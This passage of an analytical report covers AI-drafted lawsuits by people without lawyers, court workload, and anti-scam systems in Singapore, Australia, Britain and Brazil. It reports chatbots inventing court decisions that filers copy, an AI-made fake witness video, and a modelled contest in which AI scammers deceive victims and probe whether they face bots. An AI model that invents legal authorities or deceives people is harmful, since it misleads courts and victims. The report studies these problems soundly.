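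### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Debt suits became cheap for companies that could afford the systems to mass-produce them. AI now lets individuals write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, for almost nothing. Two studies found a sharp rise in federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer, which had made up about 11 per cent of the total for two decades. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) put the share at 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025. Such cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed. Both counts leave out prisoners' cases.

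These cases also generate more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3 entries on the court's record in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, so total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. Lawyers are filing more too, and entries in their cases rose by 23 per cent.

So far the courts have kept pace, with about the same share of cases without lawyers ending within 180 days as before the pandemic. But by Little's law, if cases take as long as they used to and arrive 79 per cent more often, the number open at any time will also grow by about 79 per cent. Judges may be working harder, or they may be giving each document less attention, as courts did with debt suits, but the data can't show which.

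Complaints that look AI-written do not seem to succeed more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints in two large categories of federal case for signs of AI, such as unusually even sentence lengths. Among freely written complaints, those with strong signs of AI cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that AI harmed anyone's chances. About 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, which suggests that most did not come from habitual litigants.

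Neither study proves that AI caused the rise, and signs of AI in a complaint are also uncertain evidence. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on a sample of complaints. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not include legal text. However, the detector flagged only one of the 800 pre-2023 complaints in their sample. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses.

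Estimates of how many complaints involve AI vary widely. The state figures below come from a Stanford study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* and Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

| Complaints examined | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|
| Federal, freely written by people without lawyers, late 2022 to 2025 (Cohen-Sasson) | 13.9% above the earlier baseline |
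| Federal, with or without lawyers, early 2026 (Shah and Levy) | 18% |
| Santa Clara County, excluding debt suits, 2026 (Stanford) | more than a third |
| Santa Clara County, people without lawyers only, 2026 (Stanford) | 72% |

The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own method with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations. The trend in AI use is more reliable than the estimated level at any one time. In Santa Clara, the estimated share of AI-written complaints among those filed by people without lawyers was 19 per cent as recently as 2024.

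Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that AI drafting may explain only part of the federal rise. Cases brought by people without lawyers increased by about 55 per cent, so roughly 35 of every 100 recent cases are part of the increase. Only about 10 in 100 recent complaints, including those on standard court forms, showed new signs of AI. Even if none of those people would have sued without AI, they would account for less than a third of the increase. But the detector surely misses some AI text, and a chatbot can persuade someone to sue even if it doesn't write the complaint.

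Debt collectors still add far more cases. The 30 per cent rise in Los Angeles and its neighbour on the list amounts to roughly 42,000 extra suits in a year. Nationwide, federal cases without lawyers exceeded their old average by 18,280, less than half as many. State courts also finished fewer cases in 2025 relative to the number filed, and NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* finds that the growth in filings was concentrated in contract disputes, small claims and debt.

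### Invented cases and fake witnesses

AI systems sometimes invent court decisions, and people copy them into their filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted more than 1,200 instances worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them in American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). His count includes only instances that a court noticed, so it will also rise as judges get better at checking.

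Most of these errors are probably not fraud, because the filer believed what the chatbot produced. People without lawyers are especially likely to make them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they can't use commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI invents cases. But an honest mistake takes just as long to check as a deliberate one. A chatbot can produce ten false citations in seconds, and a clerk has to search for each one.

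Courts have responded with larger penalties, and one ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. Such penalties will worry lawyers, who have money and a licence to lose, but will do less to deter people who have neither. Courts could shift some of the work of checking citations back to the people who file them by requiring a link to every decision cited, although this would not catch a real decision cited for a point it doesn't support.

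Evidence of deliberate misuse is still anecdotal. In November a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing in his own case without an attorney. He had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, an appeal judge warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). A filing ban takes few resources to impose and can stop one person from taking up a court's time, but it may also block a genuine claim later.

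Fake evidence could do more harm than fake citations because a clerk can't check it by looking it up. In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing dispute after concluding that the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, had submitted an AI-made video of a witness. The judge had noticed the witness's flat voice and repeated expressions. Better fakes will be harder to spot, particularly for judges with little time per case. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, which over four hours leaves less than two and a half minutes each. People can also claim that a genuine recording is fake, and the other side may then have to pay an expert to defend it. Nobody has a reliable count of fake evidence or of false claims that evidence is fake.

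### Whether AI can help people answer

The same tools could help someone who receives a debt suit. A chatbot can explain the deadline, ask whether the debt is too old to sue over and draft a response in a few minutes. The Debt Collection Lab found that defendants with a lawyer were 91 per cent less likely to suffer a default judgment. This shows the importance of responding but is only weak evidence for the value of legal advice, since a lawyer's first step is normally to file the response that prevents a default.

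More responses would also mean more work for courts, whose current workload is low partly because so many people never defend themselves. Suppose a court receives 100,000 debt suits a year and spends four minutes on each uncontested case and two hours on each contested one. If 6 per cent of defendants respond, the suits take about 18,000 hours. If 20 per cent respond, the same number of suits takes about 45,000 hours, two and a half times as many. The increase could be smaller if collectors drop cases they can't prove.

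There is little sign yet that AI has brought more defendants into court. In federal cases, the number of defendants representing themselves fell from an average of 4,650 a year before AI to 3,896 in 2025, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. But most debt suits are in state courts, so the federal figures are weak evidence. Chatbots also can't help victims of sewer service respond to a suit they don't know about, at least until they learn of the judgment.

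Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* describes a tool that Stanford researchers are developing with the Los Angeles court to direct people without lawyers to suitable legal help. Stanford University (2026) announced new funding in August to test ways of helping people without lawyers defend themselves, but there are no results yet. The most useful results would be the share of defendants who respond and how much time the court then spends on their cases.

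Some plaintiffs may already be benefiting. Shah and Levy found that settlements within 180 days in cases involving people without lawyers rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants may have paid to end weak claims, but others probably paid people who would once have got nothing. Settlements made up a slightly larger share of outcomes than before, so the extra cases don't appear to be mostly worthless.

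Fraud victims could benefit in the same way, since a chatbot can draft a claim for a loss too small to interest a lawyer or a detective. No court has published figures on how many victims use chatbots this way. A victim still has to name a defendant, and after a scam may be able to identify only the bank that sent the money or the owner of the account that received it.

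## Stopping the payment: Singapore, Australia, Britain and Brazil

Banks have little time to stop a fraudulent payment, because many transfers now arrive within seconds and fraudsters often move the money on within minutes. Singapore has put bank staff and police in the same office. Australia pools scam reports and is preparing new duties for companies. Britain makes banks refund victims, and Brazil lets banks hold suspicious transfers for up to an hour.

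### Police and bank staff in one office

Bank staff have worked alongside police at Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre since 2019, according to *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026). When a victim reports a transfer, officers can ask the bank directly to freeze the receiving account, then try to freeze the next one if the money has moved. The centre works with more than 180 institutions, including cryptocurrency companies and foreign police forces, and froze more than 15,000 bank accounts in 2025.

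The centre also looks for victims who haven't reported anything. Police and banks use automation to find customers who seem to be paying scammers, and text them warnings. In 2025 they texted more than 26,000 people, many of whom didn't know they were being deceived. Officers also took part in 1,266 interventions with people whose banks had noticed suspicious transfers. Police estimate that the texts saved S$267.5 million and the interventions S$72.2 million, or about S$10,000 and S$57,000 a person. These savings are as hard to verify as the FBI's, but the texts reached about 20 times as many people as the interventions.

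The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation in which similar automation prevented an estimated S$38 million in losses.

The national figures below come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*, its *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

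| Period | Scam cases | Losses | Money police froze | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46,563 | S$651.8 million | S$100.3 million (older method) | 15% |
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112.4 million | S$147.3 million | 13% |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million | S$140.5 million | 15% |
| January to June 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million | S$97.7 million | 24% |

Police call the frozen money "recovered", but victims may not have got it back. The 2023 amount isn't comparable with the later ones because police have since changed how they calculate it.

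The higher share in 2026 may mean that police and banks have become faster, but it may also reflect a change in the types of scam. Losses from business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million, while cryptocurrency losses fell by 43 per cent. A large transfer between company bank accounts is often easier to freeze than cryptocurrency. In 2024, for example, authorities intercepted US$39.3 million of a US$42.3 million payment that a Singapore company had sent to a fraudulent account in Timor-Leste.

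### Restricting a victim's own account

Some victims keep paying after their family, their bank and the police have told them they are dealing with a scammer. Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has let Singapore's police order banks to restrict such a person's accounts and credit. Police consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). An order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. The minister presenting the law called it a last resort and cited a 64-year-old woman who had lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

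Police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, and police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. The other two had run for the maximum period, so police could not extend them even if the victims still believed the scammers.

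People under an order have to ask the police for access to their own money. Ten of the 12 people asked for living expenses, and police approved the requests. Officers can handle a dozen cases individually, but thousands would create another backlog. A milder restriction, such as a limit on transfers, would require less paperwork, though the banks said it would need significant changes to their systems.

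The law lets police override an adult's decision about their own savings. This is easier to justify when police have already tried persuasion and use the power rarely, but rare use also limits how much the law can reduce national losses.

### Why falling losses don't prove that a policy worked

Scam cases in Singapore fell by 28 per cent in 2025. The new restriction orders can't explain much of the drop, because there were so few of them and cases had already fallen by 26 per cent in the six months before the law took effect.

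The effects of other measures are harder to separate. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of scammers and money mules (people whose accounts carry stolen money) charged in court rose from more than 660 to more than 940. Police also disconnected twice as many phone lines, and online platforms had to meet new anti-scam rules. Police point out that scam cases on Facebook fell by about 38 per cent between July and September 2025 from a year earlier, after its owner began verifying advertisers. But cases of all kinds were falling too, so verification may account for only part of the drop.

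Losses are an even less reliable measure than cases because a few victims can change the total. Four cases made up S$237.9 million of the losses in 2024. National losses fell by S$199.3 million the following year, so without those four cases they would have risen.

Early figures can also change. In August 2025, the Singapore Police Force reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of that year, down 12.6 per cent from a year earlier. It has since raised that figure to S$500.2 million, which reduces the fall to 4.3 per cent. Police had already raised the first-half total for 2024 by more, from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, because they reclassified cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025).

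Police report that losses fell by 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, but this compares a new figure with an earlier one that has since been revised. Comparing the first published figures for both years gives a fall of 10 per cent. If police later raise the 2026 figure by as large a proportion as they raised the 2024 one, the figures will show a rise in losses.

In the speech introducing the September bill, Goh cited a United Nations estimate that scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Singapore's losses rose by 40 per cent, which suggests that it did better than its neighbours. But reported losses in Australia fell over the same period, so either losses changed very differently from country to country or the estimate includes losses that victims didn't report.

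A stronger test would compare customers of banks that adopt a measure early with those of banks that adopt it later. Both groups face the same scammers, and any change in the law affects them equally. The comparison would still have to account for scammers who switch to banks that have not yet adopted the measure.

### Australia's losses rise again

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 as part of the country's competition and consumer regulator. It combines reports from victims, banks and other bodies, and passes details of suspicious websites, phone numbers and accounts to companies that can block them, but it doesn't prosecute anyone. In 2025 it sent more than 8,400 websites for assessment, which led to the removal of over 7,500 scam addresses.

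Losses fell for two years and then rose, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026).

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion |
| 2024 | A$2.03 billion |
| 2025 | A$2.18 billion |

The centre was open for only half of 2023, so it cannot be responsible for all of that year's fall. The 7.8 per cent rise in 2025 does not prove that it stopped working, either. Total reports fell slightly, but reports in which someone lost money rose by 11 per cent.

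Losses from the five costliest types of scam in 2025 were A$133 million lower than in 2024. Losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million, which more than accounts for the overall rise. Fraudsters may have moved to types of scam that companies were watching less closely, or the organisations supplying the data may have classified cases differently. Reporting also changed, as the financial regulator introduced a simpler online form and received many reports about a single case. Its total rose by A$42 million before the centre removed duplicates.

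Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to act against scams, but the government didn't designate those industries until May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. The framework therefore can't explain the earlier fall or the rise in 2025, except perhaps where companies prepared early.

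The delay has angered consumer groups. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Wrong direction* (2026) described the law as "gathering dust" while losses grew. The national audit office, ANAO, reported 15 major and 16 minor delays in the preparations as of March 2026.

Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages. The draft rules would also make companies refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). This would save staff time on losses too small for the police and get victims their money sooner. But as with the small pandemic loans, some people might keep false claims just under the limit, so somebody would still need to look for patterns across claims.

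### Britain makes banks pay

Britain introduced mandatory refunds for authorised push payment fraud on 7 October 2024. The victim claims from their own bank, which normally has to pay within five business days but can take up to 35 if it needs more information. The bank that received the money then reimburses the victim's bank for half. The man who sent £3,000 to a caller posing as his bank would now usually get it back, with each bank paying about £1,500.

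The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it shortly before the scheme began. Banks can deduct up to £100 from each refund, unless illness, bereavement or something similar made the customer vulnerable to the scam.

Banks can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by showing very serious carelessness in ignoring a specific warning. The negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. The scheme also excludes payments abroad, ordinary disputes with a seller, and claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. It doesn't cover the loss when a victim moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the cryptocurrency to a scammer.

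In the first nine months, banks refunded about £112 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the scheme covered, according to the regulator. This does not show whether banks prevent more fraud.

According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, the number of authorised push payment cases fell by 20 per cent in 2024, mostly before the scheme began. In the first half of 2025, the number of cases was 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12 per cent to £257.5 million. Banks may have become better at stopping small scams while investment fraudsters took more from each victim. These totals can't show what would have happened without the scheme.

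### Does liability make banks careful or customers careless?

Banks have more reason to prevent fraud when they have to pay for it. The British arrangement also gives the receiving bank a reason to check who opens accounts, because it bears a share of the cost. Otherwise, it could profit from careless sign-ups while the victim's bank paid for the resulting fraud.

Splitting the cost, however, gives each bank less reason to spend money on prevention. Suppose it costs the victim's bank £40 to call a customer about a suspicious £3,000 payment. Suppose also that one in 50 such payments is fraudulent and that the call always exposes the fraud. Each call then prevents an average loss of £60. A bank that had to refund the full amount would make the calls, but one that had to refund half would save only £30 for each £40 call and might not make them. Regulators can correct this by requiring certain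 checks as well as refunds.

Guaranteed refunds might also make customers careless. The number of British cases has fallen, which is evidence against a large effect, although better checks by banks could be hiding a small one. Many victims believe they are protecting their savings or helping someone they love, so they are unlikely to be thinking about a refund. False claims are a more obvious risk, since two people can arrange a payment between themselves and report it as a scam.

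Fraudsters can also steer victims towards payments that banks don't have to refund. The limits of Britain's refund rules give fraudsters a reason to prefer foreign accounts and cryptocurrency, but the country's national totals don't show how often they have switched to them.

Singapore's experience suggests that some fraudsters will switch to other ways of getting paid. Police there have seen scammers ask for cash, gold and luxury watches, and tell victims to send money to accounts outside the main banks. Cryptocurrency rose from 6.8 per cent of losses in 2023 to 24.3 per cent in 2024, but has since fallen to 16 per cent, so such a shift can be reversed. Even when fraudsters switch, having to buy cryptocurrency or carry cash to a stranger will put off some potential victims.

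### Six analysts and Brazil's instant payments

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A transfer takes seconds, and the sender's bank can't reverse it. Victims can ask for their money back through a central recovery process, but in 2025 it returned only 9 per cent of the money in accepted claims. In one case, a gang moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

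A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night while an analyst reviews it. If the analyst doesn't finish in time, the money goes through.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system with about a million accounts. Some settings come from official documents, four were fitted to central bank statistics for 2025, and the rest are listed as assumptions. With those settings fixed, the simulated recovery process returned 9.6 per cent of the contested money, close to the real 9 per cent. The simulation was less accurate for February to April 2026, after the rules had begun to change, returning 11.4 per cent compared with the real 14.2 per cent.

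The simulation gives each transfer a risk score and has six analysts review suspicious ones. A typical review takes six minutes, and the usual number of alerts fills about 80 per cent of the team's time. The analysts recognise 55 per cent of scams in which the victim was talked into paying. There are no public data on how long real reviews take or how accurate they are, so the researchers had to assume both.

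The best of their rules blocked the most suspicious transfers automatically and sent other doubtful ones to the analysts.

| Simulated conditions | Alerts that expired before review | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | none issued | 79% |
| Six analysts, with more on duty at busy times | 2% | 12% |
| The same hours spread evenly over the day | 52% | 27% |
| Three analysts, with more on duty at busy times | 77% | 32% |

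Changing the shifts made a large difference without adding staff. Halving the team did even more damage, although the automatic blocks still stopped some fraud.

The researchers then increased the amount of fraud without changing the team or the limits on alerts. At twice the usual rate, victims still lost only about 12 per cent of their money under the best rule. At five times the rate, there were more alerts than the staff could handle, and the rules caught between 9 and 16 per cent of the money before it left the victim's account, compared with 32 to 57 per cent at the usual rate. Under one of the rules, 56 per cent of alerts expired.

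Victims lost between 37 and 59 per cent of the money, depending on the rule. Because there was also five times as much fraud, even at 37 per cent they lost about 15 times as much money as under the best rule at the usual rate of fraud.

This result comes from a model, not from observing a real bank. The researchers did not test a larger team at five times the fraud rate, so the result doesn't show how many analysts would have been enough. They also kept the limits on alerts fixed, so staffing wasn't the only constraint. The model assumes that every bank uses the same rule, so a transfer that one bank misses may still be stopped when the fraudster tries to move the money again.

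But the model does show how private screening can run out of capacity, just as a fraud squad can. An alert that expires is like a report the police close unread, except that the payment also goes through. Banks can hire analysts faster than a government can appoint judges, and they can automate more of their decisions. Both cost money, and automation also shifts some of the burden to honest customers.

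### Delays, false alarms and frozen accounts

Fraud is rare enough that even accurate software stops many honest payments. In Brazil, about one transfer in 18,000 leads to an accepted fraud claim. Software that caught every fraud and wrongly flagged only one honest transfer in 1,000 would still flag about 18 honest transfers for each fraudulent one.

At the usual fraud rate, the best rule in the Brazilian simulation wrongly refused about 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days. Analysts made 361 of those mistakes, so human review doesn't prevent every wrongful refusal. When the researchers made the scoring software very inaccurate, the same rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers. They estimated that the inconvenience from these refusals did several times as much harm as the fraud.

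Delaying a payment does less harm than refusing it and gives the customer time to reconsider. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Singapore's main banks have added steps for transfers that would drain a large account, and the country's financial regulator acknowledges that these steps will also affect legitimate payments.

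Longer delays can help analysts get through a busy afternoon, but they don't help for long if alerts keep arriving faster than the team can review them.

Freezing an entire account can do much more damage. Singapore's September 2026 bill proposed letting police disable an account for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, if they suspect someone has used it or will use it for a scam. Police could act before any money arrived, when a freeze is most useful but the evidence is often weakest. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026) warned that people whose only account was frozen might be unable to receive their salaries or pay for medical care.

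People could apply to the police for living expenses and appeal to the police commissioner, who could appoint a senior officer to decide. An MP asked for an independent appeal channel outside the police. The minister replied that scammers would probably coach mules on how to appeal, so officers would have to examine each case carefully. Suppose police disabled 15,000 accounts a year, about as many as the Anti-Scam Centre froze in 2025, and 2 per cent belonged to innocent people. Each year, 300 innocent people would need a quick answer from officers who were also handling appeals from guilty people.

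Members of parliament also asked the government to publish the number of frozen accounts, and the minister said he would consider it. He said police had used a related power to issue over 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026 and had received only six requests to reconsider. That doesn't necessarily mean police made few mistakes, because the owner of a small foreign website may not know that people in Singapore can't reach it. Checking a random sample of blocked sites and accounts would give a better estimate of the error rate.

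### Bots that pose as victims

An AI system can also pretend to fall for a scam. The Australian company TPG Telecom has tested chatbots from Apate.AI that keep phone scammers talking and collect information from them. The chatbots have taken up a total of seven months of scammers' time. That is at most about 5,100 hours, counting all 24 hours of each day, which is less than two days' work for a scam compound where 300 people each work ten hours a day.

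A bot can do more damage by getting a scammer to reveal the bank account he wants the victim to pay. The bank can then investigate the account and freeze it before a real victim sends money. Test purchases once helped card networks find the banks that spammers used in a similar way. The FBI's payment freezes usually begin after someone has paid.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between AI scammers and AI agents posing as victims. The scammer first builds trust and gives out account details only near the end. With every reply, it reassesses whether it is talking to a real victim. If it gives up too easily, it loses people who would have paid, but if it is too trusting, it exposes an account that a bank can shut down, and it has to buy another.

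In the model, scams become unprofitable once bots make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. If both sides improve at the same pace, the bots gain the advantage, because better imitation of victims helps them more than better detection helps scammers. That result depends on settings the researchers chose, and nobody has shown that enough bots could reach real scammers to make scams unprofitable.

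Banks would also have to check what the bots found. A scammer who suspected a bot could give it an innocent person's account number, and a bank that froze accounts automatically would then cut that person off from their money.
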